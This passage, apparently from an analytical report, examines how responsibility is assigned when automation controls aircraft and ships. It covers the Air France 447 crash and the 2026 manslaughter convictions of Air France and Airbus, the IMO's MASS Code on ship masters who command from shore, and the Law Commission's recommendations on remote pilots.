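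5. Section 91.3 and early news reports already direct attention to the person nearest the controls.

The operator therefore takes more blame than their share of control justifies. Under the third and fourth premises, this can happen even if nobody sets out to make the operator a scapegoat. For smaller aeroplanes, the American guidance that Elish and Hwang cite gives a pilot three seconds to respond to an autopilot malfunction in the cruise and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure.

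Elish does not think this happens in every automated system. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard about the problem. Elish therefore expects the effect to be strongest just after a well-publicised accident. The article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, although Elish thinks those perceptions can influence courts and official reports.

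Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, told a conference in San Diego that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). Under the FAA's rules, this applies to remote pilots as well as those on board. Pritchett added that most automation cannot recognise its own limits and ask for help, so the human has to detect the problem and intervene in time. By contrast, a captain who hands the controls to a copilot can expect the copilot to speak up when something seems wrong.

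### Air France 447

Elish's main example from aviation is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board and crashed into the Atlantic. Searchers took almost two years to recover its flight recorders from the ocean floor. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its final report of July 2012.

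The flight carried three pilots so that each could rest. At about two in the morning the captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit for his break. He had implicitly chosen the pilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 hours, as his relief. The copilot in the left-hand seat had more than twice as many hours and a managerial job in the airline's operations centre. The BEA found that leadership soon passed to the more experienced copilot without anyone formally transferring command.

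Ten minutes later ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds became unreliable, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode without the envelope protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

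The pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and raised the nose. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague called out that they had lost the speed readings, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough, and the aircraft kept climbing towards 38,000 feet as its speed fell.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither man ever mentioned the warning. The BEA could only suggest reasons:

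- Other alarms may have drowned it out.
- Two brief warnings just after the disconnection may have made it seem false.
- The pilot may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast.
- The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, had come back and was indicating a slight climb.
- He may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. At almost the same moment the stall warning stopped, although the stall was now severe. The aircraft's computers rejected readings of the wing's angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning could not sound. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The recordings end at 2:14:28,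 and nobody survived the crash.

According to the BEA, the engines responded normally and the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded throughout. But the crew received no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed, and the cockpit had no direct display of the wing's angle to the airflow. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and neither called for that procedure. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The BEA included the crew's mistakes in the chain of events and attributed them to gaps in training, poor displays, a warning that was easy to doubt and an industry-wide failure to learn from earlier incidents. It also criticised the underlying assumption that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure, neither of which this crew did.

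In Elish's reading, the automation performed as designed after a mechanical fault, which left the Air France pilots as the only faulty part. American news reports focused on the crew's loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the BEA's report, and CNN did not mention the known problem with the probes until the second half of its story. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article that said the new Airbus A320 would protect people from "any dumb moves by the pilot". She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react, but thinks the system around them had made it hard for them to act on it.

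This account fits the press coverage better than it fits the BEA's report, which strongly criticized the training and the cockpit design. It also shifts the subject slightly away from command, because most of the blame fell on a junior copilot who happened to be flying. The doctrine of command assigns responsibility by office, while a moral crumple zone puts the blame on whoever is closest. On flight 447 these were different people during the most critical minute and a half.

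### The prosecution of Air France and Airbus

The pilots were dead, so the criminal case was against the companies. Investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, but the Paris Court of Appeal sent it to trial in May 2021, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris's chronology (2026). On 17 April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The acquittal would have supported Elish's argument well had it stood.

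Prosecutors appealed ten days later. On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each of them 225,000 euros, the maximum. Its summary of the faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four against Airbus:

- Airbus did not provide a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- It had not introduced a new stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
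- It rated the loss of airspeed "major" when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
- It was slow to tell the airlines what it knew.

Air France had not trained its crews for the situation, and it had made poor use of their reports of similar icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. It had begun replacing the probes, but the first modified aircraft was ready only on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. EASA had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to require new probes.

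The court rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes it as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court's own summary, however, describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths. This implies that something else was the direct cause, and the crew's handling is the obvious candidate. Under French law, ordinary negligence is still enough to convict a company that contributed indirectly to a death, while an individual in the same position must have committed a graver fault. The judgment concerns only the companies' guilt and does not imply that the pilots flew well.

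The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the verdict in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) and said it was unacceptable to put the responsibility on the pilots alone. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions at the first trial. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews questions of law. No ruling after the May judgment had been reported by early December 2026, so the convictions are not final.

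For now, the judgment weakens the claim that blame settles on the crew, at least in a criminal court. The judges looked beyond the crew to a missing message, a severity rating and a training programme, the kinds of distant cause that Elish says people overlook. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Paris court also fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same sum for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed all 116 people on a flight from Ouagadougou to Algiers.

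The timing gives Elish more support. The public read about the pilots' mistakes in 2012, but the companies were not convicted until 2026, and each company's fine came to less than 1,000 euros per person killed. Because the pilots died, prosecutors also never had to decide whether to charge them. Courts have imprisoned shipmasters who survived their accidents, so a verdict against two companies may be a poor guide to what happens to a commander who lives.

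### Whether the crew's authority was empty

The crew of flight 447 clearly had two of the four things a commander needs for substantive authority. They had the technical means, since the aircraft did what they commanded, and nobody was going to punish them for lowering the nose. They had little time, because the aircraft left its safe limits in less than a minute. The information they needed was available, but it was mixed with false speeds, misleading guidance and an alarm that stopped at the wrong moment.

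That describes an authority that was badly supported but not empty. The case that it was empty would be much stronger if the software had counteracted the pilots' inputs, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

A critic can fairly respond that a power is worth little if an ordinary trained crew can't be expected to use it. The best test of whether they can is how other crews handled the same failure. Air France crews met this kind of icing several times in 2008 and 2009 without losing an aircraft. But the BEA also found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, and that many had doubted the stall warning. So crews usually came through safely, but not in the way the designers had planned, and the safety margin was probably thinner than anyone had realised.

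Elish's cases are disasters, so they cannot show how often human control works. According to Pritchett, a technical malfunction occurs on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and the pilots typically deal with it without anyone else noticing.

Training will not solve everything, though. Pritchett cited a 1951 National Research Council report that described people as poor monitors. If training cannot make someone good at watching for a failure that might come once in a career, making that person responsible for catching it achieves little, and designers should change the task. Pritchett wants automation that reports what it is doing, explains its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp and requests help as it nears its limits. She also wants pilots to fly more and leave dull work, such as routine radio calls, to the machine. The autopilot on flight 447 signalled that it had disconnected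 but not why, and the appeal court listed that missing explanation first among Airbus's faults.

### Answering for a machine one chose to use

Lawyers reply that people are routinely responsible for things they do not control from moment to moment. In 1969 Milton Packin contested a speeding ticket in New Jersey, arguing that the cruise control had been operating the car. The court held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is "no less responsible for its operation if the device fails". In 1977 Keith Baker argued that his cruise control had been defective, and he lost too. Employers likewise pay for accidents that their drivers cause.

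On this view, the mismatch Pritchett describes is deliberate and useful. People who must answer for a machine have a reason to learn its faults, watch it and switch it off in time. A captain who could shed responsibility by engaging the autopilot would have less reason to do so.

The reply is persuasive about responsibility in general, but it depends on the operator having had a choice. Packin could have worked the pedal himself. An airline captain flies the aircraft the company bought, under procedures the company wrote, and in Klein and the Washington case the courts blamed pilots for *not* using the autopilot. Pilots have little choice if they can be at fault whether or not they use it.

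Elish and Hwang consider the same reply about driverless cars and answer that buyers cannot judge the risk, while the manufacturer has the performance data and can change the design most cheaply. They would therefore hold manufacturers strictly liable unless they disclose how the system makes decisions and give users adequate guidance and controls. They concede that training leaves pilots better placed than car buyers. That advantage was small on flight 447, because the crew's training had not covered the failure they met, and the airline, not the crew, had the reports from others who had already met it.

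## The case that a master can command from shore: the IMO code for autonomous ships

The pilots of flight 447 were at the controls and still could not manage the aircraft. A third view of command holds that commanders' location matters less than what they know and can do. It treats command as a legal office, a set of powers and duties attached to a person. Someone ashore can hold that office as well as anyone on the bridge if they have a clear picture of the ship and working controls.

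IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is built largely on this idea. The Maritime Safety Committee, which writes IMO's ship safety rules, adopted it as resolution MSC.595(111) on 21 May 2026 and invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should". It covers cargo ships within SOLAS on which software or people ashore can perform functions that a crew would otherwise perform. Extra automation alone does not bring a ship under the Code, and passenger ships are excluded.

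The Code supplements SOLAS and the ISM Code without replacing either. On an ordinary reading, a master ashore therefore keeps the protections those texts give masters, including overriding authority under section 5.2 of the ISM Code.

### How the drafters reached a master ashore

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the Code as the result of nearly a decade of negotiations, legal work and trials at sea. Three IMO committees, for safety, legal affairs and port formalities, began by reviewing their own treaties for rules that an autonomous ship could not meet. The safety committee's review, described in IMO's *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021), used four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated processes to a fully autonomous one. In many of the treaties, it was unclear what "master",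 "crew" or "responsible person" meant once people had left the ship.

The committees then set up a joint working group on the problems they shared. Elsayed writes in *MASS* that its first session, in September 2022, discussed the liability and responsibilities of the master and crew. IMO also sought legal help from the Comité Maritime International, which brings together national associations of maritime lawyers. Birch Reynardson (2023) writes in *IWG on MASS* that the lawyers' paper first addressed how to reallocate the roles of master and crew when people control a ship from a centre ashore.

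IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* reports that the group agreed in April 2023 that every MASS should have a human master, however autonomous the ship is. The master may not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else is aboard. Wherever the master is, he or she should have the means to intervene.

Marine Link reported at the time that the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, did not apply to masters and operators in a remote operations centre. However, II/14.1.3 of the adopted Code allows the flag State's maritime administration to treat the centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge or engine room, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules may also apply to the people in it.

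The third session, in May 2024, considered how much of the job a master could delegate. According to IMO's *Measures to Address Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2024), the group agreed that a master can delegate certain tasks, which it did not list, but not the overriding authority and responsibility. One view at the session was that changing masters with every watch at a centre might make it hard for each master to carry out the role properly, even though frequent changes are common in the ferry industry.

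Marine Link reported that by the summer of 2025 the drafters had finished 18 chapters, and that the main one left was on the human element. Another working group took up that chapter in the autumn and again discussed delegating the master's tasks. In May 2026 the safety committee agreed that the Code needed no separate provisions on the subject "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

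That decision leaves the division of labour to each shipping company and flag State. Masters of ordinary ships have always delegated the watch to their officers, so the omission may do little harm on a well-run ship. But an officer on the bridge works near the master's cabin, under customs that everyone on board knows. A remote operations centre has no such customs yet, and a company could leave its master with little to do beyond signing the voyage plan.

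### What the Code gives the master

The first of the master provisions, II/8.7.2, is based on the premise that operating a ship without any human interaction has limits. The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should therefore always be able and prepared to take over from the software without risk to the outcome of the task. The pilots of flight 447 did not meet this demanding standard.

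The central rule, in II/8.7.3, is that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene when necessary. This pairs responsibility with control, much as Billings wanted for pilots. II/8.7.4 adds that crew or remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, neither of which the older texts on command provide for. On paper, the Code covers information, time and technical means, which are three of the four conditions for substantive authority.

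The fourth condition, freedom to use the authority without punishment, gets much less attention. Under II/11.2.3.5, a company should consider "maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master" when writing its safety management system. The phrase appears in a list about staff safety and well-being, between responsibilities in MASS operations and emotional pressure. It adds little to section 5.2 of the ISM Code.

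A master ashore may need more protection than that. II/11.3 allows a separate management company to run remote operations centres under its own safety system, which supplements the shipowner's, so the master could work for one company and command another company's ship. The ban on interference in SOLAS regulation V/34-1 should still help, because it is not limited to the master's employer. But the ban would be harder to apply in an open-plan office, where a manager can walk over and ask the master why the ship has slowed down.

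Under II/13.3.9, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times, although only the operator in charge of a task should normally handle its alerts. The same chapter calls for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, and for each alert to explain the consequences well enough for the operator to choose a response. If designers manage that, a master will not face dozens of separate fault messages, as the crew of Qantas 32 did.

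The provisions on who the master is and where the master works come in the chapter on manning, and closely follow the text that Germany and its co-sponsors had proposed:

- **II/14.2.1.10:** the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, in every mode.
- **II/14.2.1.11:** the master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
- **II/14.2.1.12:** if there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be there too.
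- **II/14.2.1.13:** several masters may take turns during one voyage.
- **II/14.2.1.14:** only one master should be responsible for the ship at any given time.
- **II/14.2.1.15:** when command passes to a centre, within one or between two, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility.

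Paragraph .12 limits the office theory more than any other paragraph does. In practice, it allows a master to command from shore only when no one is aboard. If command were purely an office, the presence of a cook or an engineer would make no difference to where the master should be. The drafters evidently thought that people at sea are owed a master who is with them. The committee reaffirmed the paragraph in May 2026, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*.

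It also creates a problem when a ship with nobody on board rescues people. Under chapter 21, a MASS and its centre should have a plan that lets the master help people in distress. The ship should be able to accommodate survivors until they reach a place of safety, and they should have a way to talk to the centre. Once the first survivor boards, the ship has a person but no master on board, and paragraph .12, read literally, would require a master to join it. The drafters can hardly have meant that, since chapter 21 provides for survivors to talk to people ashore, but the Code makes no exception for rescues.

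Under III/16.4.1 of the code, the navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has checked and approved it. This applies even if the software drew up the plan. To avoid a collision, the system may alter course or speed without the master's approval, and under III/16.4.4 it may leave the planned route within preset limits. If conditions call for a larger departure, it should alert the master.

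The other power is to override the navigation system. Under III/16.5, people should be able to do this from any location where they can control navigation. The means of override should be simple, work immediately, and be independent of that system. A master on the bridge could use a switch and a steering lever, but a master ashore has to send a signal over a communications link. If the link is down, the signal will not reach the ship, even if the override is independent of the navigation software.

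The Code does not define "master". Its definition of "onboard crew" includes a master who is physically on board, and it defines a "remote operator" as a qualified person who operates functions of the ship from a centre. The Code does not specify whether a master ashore is also a remote operator, but presumably one is, and so must have qualifications at least equal to STCW's.

### One master and several ships

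The economic case for moving masters ashore is much stronger if each can command more than one ship. The Code neither permits nor forbids this. Paragraph .14 prohibits a ship from having two masters at the same time, but the Code has no similar rule against one master commanding two ships.

The joint working group accepted the idea in principle in 2023 and left the committees to work out the conditions, but they never did. The draft submission by Germany and its co-sponsors, circulated to member governments in the Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/MSC 110* (2025), called the question critical to defining the master's role in emergencies and said that nobody had yet discussed it in detail.

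Several provisions assume that one centre will run several ships. Under II/5.9.4, such a centre should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, stating how many people the ship needs and what qualifications they must have. It should also have a "MASS ROC Master Plan" for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag State concerned must approve. ("Master" here describes the plan, not the person in command.) Under II/6.4.2, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. Workstations that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

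A company could argue from this that one person may appear as master in three manning documents at once. A flag State could answer that each document has to be satisfied separately, so three ships need three masters. The second reading fits the rest of the Code better. Under II/13.4.3, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of a ship in an emergency until the emergency is over. A master who does that for one ship has no attention left for the other two, yet remains responsible for them at all times. The master could transfer those two ships to a colleague, but paragraph .15 requires a proper handover, which nobody can prepare in the first minutes of a fire.

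Sharing a master is easier to justify for ships at anchor or far out at sea with little traffic. One master might well supervise five such ships safely. The Code does not distinguish them from ships in a crowded strait, so for now each flag State has to decide whether to do so.

### Whether the law of the sea requires a master on board

IMO cannot amend UNCLOS, so command from shore is legally secure only if article 94 permits it. Article 94(4)(b) requires the flag State to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, and that the crew is appropriate in qualification and numbers for the ship.

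Lawyers who think this permits a master ashore argue that being in charge describes a person's role rather than their location. The preceding paragraph, 94(4)(a), requires each ship to have charts and navigational instruments "on board", so the drafters specified a location when they wanted one. Some national laws also define the role without specifying a location. Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, for example, defines a master as anyone, except a pilot, who has command or charge of a ship. Robert Veal and Michael Tsimplis, in *The Integration of Unmanned Ships into the Lex Maritima* (2017), argued that a controller ashore can fill the master's role.

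Henrik Ringbom, a specialist in the law of the sea, stressed the convention's flexibility in *Regulating Autonomous Ships* (2019). Article 94(5) requires flag States to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices" when they carry out these duties, and for shipping those come mainly from IMO. The convention therefore sets the duties but leaves much of their content to rules that governments can change, including rules on manning.

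The opposing argument relies on context. Governments negotiated UNCLOS when every merchant ship had a master aboard, and they wrote other provisions on that assumption. Article 98 requires the flag State to make masters help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to "the ship, the crew or the passengers". The requirement that a crew be appropriate in number also fits poorly with a ship that has no crew. Aldo Chircop, a maritime lawyer at Dalhousie University in Canada, is among the more cautious scholars. His *Testing International Legal Regimes* (2017) treats automated merchant ships as a test for conventions drafted with crewed ships in mind.

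The most direct statement that a master must be aboard came from a government delegation at the joint working group's session in May 2024. It argued that the master's overriding authority does not depend on technology and that the ISM Code, as drafted, implies a master on board. It accepted that a master could sometimes work from a remote centre, but warned that loosely defined transfers of responsibility to shore could undermine the existing rules, according to the IMO's record.

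The text better supports the permissive reading. The contrast between the two halves of article 94(4) is hard to explain otherwise, and article 98 can apply to a master who directs a rescue from a distance. But the argument from article 94(5) still has a weakness. Although the MASS Code's preamble uses almost the same phrase as the convention, "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices", a voluntary code in use since July can hardly have won general acceptance already. A binding code in force for most of the world's fleet would nearly settle the matter.

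Until then, coastal States matter as much as scholars. Article 21 of UNCLOS stops a coastal State from imposing its own manning rules on foreign ships in innocent passage, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. It is debatable whether this protects an uncrewed ship. Ports are simpler, since a State can set conditions for entry. According to IMO, one State said at the May 2026 session that the work on MASS must be consistent with UNCLOS on the responsibilities of the flag State and the master. It also suggested strict liability for the more autonomous ships and reserved the right to regulate the entry of MASS into its waters.

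Commanding from shore also complicates jurisdiction over the master. A ship on the high seas is under the authority of its flag State, but a master in an office in another country is under that country's authority, and its police and labour inspectors can enter the office. IMO's Legal Committee concluded that the flag State and the host State would need to make arrangements with each other. One delegation to the joint working group added that a remote operations centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag State's territory. None of this makes it unlawful for a master to be ashore, but a flag State that cannot inspect the centre will struggle to ensure that anyone is in charge of the ship.

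### When the link fails

The hardest case for command from shore is the loss of the connection, which the Code covers at length. Under the Code, connectivity should survive any single failure, and the people in the centre should know the state of the link. If the ship can no longer stay within its approved operating limits, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have defined, assessed for risk and tested in advance. This state should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes. The ship should also be able to drop anchor by itself, and its machinery should tolerate the loss of the link.

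In an invented example, a small cargo ship with nobody on board is following a coast at night at 10 knots, about 300 metres a minute. Its master is in a centre 400 kilometres away. The flag State has approved one fallback state for this stretch, in which the ship slows to 4 knots, keeps to its planned track, warns nearby ships by radio and avoids any that come close. If that becomes unsafe, the ship follows a contingency plan and anchors in a charted area.

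| Minute | What happens | Information | Time | Technical means | Freedom from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main link fails and the backup takes over | Slightly reduced | Enough | Full control | Present |
| 2 | The backup fails too | A last picture that is going out of date | Running out | None | Present, but useless |
| 3 | The ship enters its fallback state | A guess based on the approved plan | None that helps | None | Present, but useless |
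| 11 | A fishing boat crosses ahead and the ship turns away | Reports from the coastguard | Too little | Requests to other people | Present, but nearly useless |
| 26 | The link returns | Complete, but the master has to absorb it | Depends on the traffic | Full control | Present |

At minute 0 the master still has real authority. The backup has less capacity, so it carries the most important data first, but the master can still see the traffic, slow the ship or send it to anchor. A cautious master might slow or anchor the ship at once, because after one more failure the master will be unable to do either. The owner may dislike the delay, but V/34-1 protects the master's decision.

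Two minutes later, the master has none of that. The screen shows the fishing boats' old positions, and the ship has travelled some 600 metres since the trouble began. The Code requires a MASS to be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the notification cannot reach them while both links are down. The master can only infer from the approved plan that the ship has slowed down.

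By minute 11 the master has probably telephoned the coastguard, which may have the ship on radar, and asked it to warn other vessels. The call is worth making, but it is closer to what a worried owner might do than to command. The navigation system deals with the fishing boat on its own, and the master could not stop it from making a wrong turn. If the ship turns in time, the people who designed and tested the system deserve the credit.

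When the link comes back, the ship has covered nearly three kilometres in its fallback state. The master needs to understand what has changed before taking over, and II/8.7.4 provides for ample time to do so. That time is easy to provide if the sea is empty, but if the fishing boat has turned back across the bow, the master has to either act on an incomplete understanding of the situation or leave the software in charge a little longer.

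Under II/14.2.1.10, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship for all 26 minutes, but by the four-part test the master's authority is nominal for 24 of them. While the link is down, the master ashore is in the same position as the owner in Bristol whose ship was off Java, except that nobody is aboard to take charge instead.

Defenders of shore command reply that masters on conventional ships remain responsible while they sleep. The officer of the watch may avoid a fishing boat without telling the master until morning. Defenders argue that the navigation system in its fallback state serves the same function, following standing orders that the master has approved. The comparison is fair for short interruptions in easy waters. It is weaker in a real emergency, because an officer can wake the master in less than a minute and can think of actions that the standing orders do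 not include.

Another problem with the reply is that the orders are not the master's own. In the Code, the fallback states are part of the ship's concept of operations, which the company or builder seeking approval writes and the flag State's administration accepts. A master who joins later inherits them. The master does have to approve the voyage plan before the ship can sail (III/16.4.1), so a master who thinks the backup link is too weak for a busy coast can insist on another route or refuse to leave. Like the airline captain at the gate, the master ashore has the most authority before departure. Once the link is lost, even the software cannot adopt a new plan, because only the master could approve one.

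This suggests that a company serious about the master's office should give its masters a say in which fallback states the ship uses, and let them reject a passage on which losing contact would be dangerous. The Code in substance requires that masters be able to reject such a passage, but it doesn't require that they have a say in the fallback states.

The joint working group had considered what should happen when a ship with people aboard loses its link to shore. Some suggested that someone on board with a master's qualifications should take over the master's tasks until contact resumed. Others answered that qualifications alone would not be enough. Paragraph .12 mostly avoids this problem by putting the master on board, so the lost link remains a problem for ships with no one aboard. Losing the link then puts no crew at risk, but it still endangers the people on the fishing boat. Elsayed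 argues for adequate crewing as a precaution, even during the experimental stage, because safety of life at sea must not suffer while the industry learns.

### Where people command ships from shore today

The example is invented partly because real ones are scarce. According to IMO, the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is limited, though a growing number are in successful trials. Most of the larger cargo ships in these trials have sailed with a master on board, so they provide more evidence about the technology than about command from shore.

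Japan has one of the biggest programmes. It told the May 2026 session that the second stage of MEGURI 2040, which the Nippon Foundation supports, had run trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. This stage aims to lay the technical, regulatory and operational groundwork for commercial use. The ships have carried crews in these trials, so a person on the bridge could take over if the centre lost contact.

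Norway's best-known project is the *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser along a short stretch of coast. It entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew, and the plan was to remove people in stages. The grocery distributor ASKO has two 67-metre electric vessels, each built to carry 16 trailers across the Oslofjord. They also began work with crews. Massterly supports both projects from a centre it runs in Horten.

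Smaller vessels have gone further with remote operation. Reach Subsea, a Norwegian survey company, built the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* to work with nobody aboard. In 2022 operators in Essex guided the 12-metre *Maxlimer* over the crater of an undersea volcano in Tonga. In Belgium, the company Seafar lets captains steer inland barges with reduced crews from a control centre.

These vessels show that people ashore can navigate remotely, sometimes from very far away, but they are poor evidence about a master's authority over a large merchant ship. A 12-metre survey boat that loses its link can stop and wait with little danger to anyone, and a barge on a canal has a bank on either side. Their operators don't have to make the decisions that test a master, such as whether to enter harbour in a gale against the charterer's wishes. Governments know this, so they chose to start with a voluntary code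 and a period of learning.

### Dissent and the road to a binding code

Delegations generally supported finishing the Code at the May 2026 session, and the objections in IMO's record of the session mostly concern issues the Code leaves for later. The Cook Islands complained that the text paid too little attention to the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers from developing countries. Other delegations pointed out that many of those countries lack the experts and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. One delegation thought nobody had enough experience of remote operations centres to decide whether one could count as part of the bridge, although the Code now allows it.

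Delegations disagreed most sharply about the timetable. Under it, the committee would start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this was unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it.

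A quick binding code would end the uncertainty over article 94(5) and give masters ashore enforceable rights in place of recommendations. But it might also fix the rules before anyone has commanded enough uncrewed ships from shore to know what the rules should be. The case for waiting looks stronger, since the open questions still include how many ships one master may have and which tasks a master may delegate. A four-year delay would do little harm if ships can already sail under the voluntary Code.

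In the meantime, governments have agreed to an "experience-building phase", in which they will report how the Code works in practice. The May session ran out of time to design the phase. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, South Korea had proposed three stages, and One Sea, an industry association, had proposed standardised data and strict deadlines. The safety committee's next session, MSC 112 in December 2026, was due to set up a working group to draft the framework and a reporting template. No outcome had been published by 5 December.

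The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey most of the world's merchant ships, has a working group developing industry guidelines on autonomous navigation, connectivity and cybersecurity (IACS, 2026). Neither guidelines nor a binding code can settle how much command a master ashore has without data on how often the link between ship and shore fails, how long it stays down, and what the ship does in the meantime.

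## The case for moving the commander's duties to the operator

IMO's code makes a human master responsible for a ship in every mode of operation, even when a failed link leaves the master able to do little more than telephone the coastguard. By contrast, the Law Commission of England and Wales argued that a flight should have a commander only if somebody can intervene in it, and that otherwise most of the commander's duties should belong to the company that operates the aircraft.

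The Law Commission reached this position in its final report on aviation autonomy, published on 20 May 2026, the day before IMO adopted its code. The report followed a three-year review for the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator. The review covered drones and VTOLs, small aircraft that take off vertically and would carry up to ten people on short trips. The recommendations change nothing until the government acts on them, and ministers have a year from publication to say in full which they accept.

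Elish complained that people answer for machines they barely control, and Billings wanted designers to give pilots their control back. The Commission's approach leaves the duties with pilots until they have no control.

### Anyone able to intervene is a remote pilot

The Law Commission (2024) explained when it began consulting that existing British regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which an uncrewed aircraft flies without a remote pilot being able to intervene. Recommendation 1 of its final report keeps the matching definition of a remote pilot. Being able to intervene is therefore enough to make someone a remote pilot. An employee who watches a drone fly itself for an hour, and could change its course at any moment, is its remote pilot for the whole hour. This is close to the old rule in Annex 2, under which a pilot-in-command is responsible "whether manipulating the controls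 or not".

Recommendation 2 would give the remote pilot of a commercial air transport flight, such as one with paying passengers, all the responsibilities of a "commander" in the narrower sense used in the air operations regulation. Recommendations 3 and 4 would extend the terms "pilot" and "pilot-in-command" to remote pilots wherever Britain's main aviation rules apply to uncrewed aircraft. Otherwise, a remote pilot might escape a duty only because the drafter assumed the pilot would be in a cockpit.

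Remote pilots would also get powers, which the Commission describes as the ultimate authority to refuse to begin a flight and the ability to end one early. Before a VTOL took off, its remote pilot would have to make sure it was airworthy, properly loaded and within its weight limits. A pilot in an office can't walk round the aircraft, so ground staff would probably do much of the checking while the remote pilot kept the legal responsibility. The Commission suggests guidance on what to do when reports from the ground leave doubt.

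The Commission was therefore willing to let passengers fly with their commander on the ground, whereas under IMO's code the master should be on the ship if anyone else is. To make up for the commander's absence, it would give people on board some of the commander's authority, but not the power to steer. The remote pilot could authorise passengers to restrain someone dangerous, and passengers could act alone if the danger was immediate and they could not get the pilot's permission in time. Cabin crew, if there were any, could use the commander's wider powers to keep order whenever they could not reach the pilot. Passengers would also need a way to contact a crew member at all times.

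The definition is weak because it depends only on whether a person can intervene, which meets just one of the four conditions for substantive authority, the technical means. Someone with two seconds to press a working button is as much a remote pilot as someone with ten minutes. The definition also gives companies an awkward incentive. If a company keeps a person at a console who is able to intervene, that person carries the pilot's duties, but if it removes that ability, the duties fall on the company. A company worried about its own liability might therefore keep the person and the button even if neither was much use, which could easily create Elish's moral crumple zone.

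The Commission would answer that the company always keeps some responsibility. Recommendation 10 would require anyone operating remotely piloted VTOLs to have adequate means for the work, use only qualified people, manage fatigue and prepare for foreseeable emergencies. A company that gave one pilot an impossible job would probably breach those duties itself.

### One pilot for several aircraft

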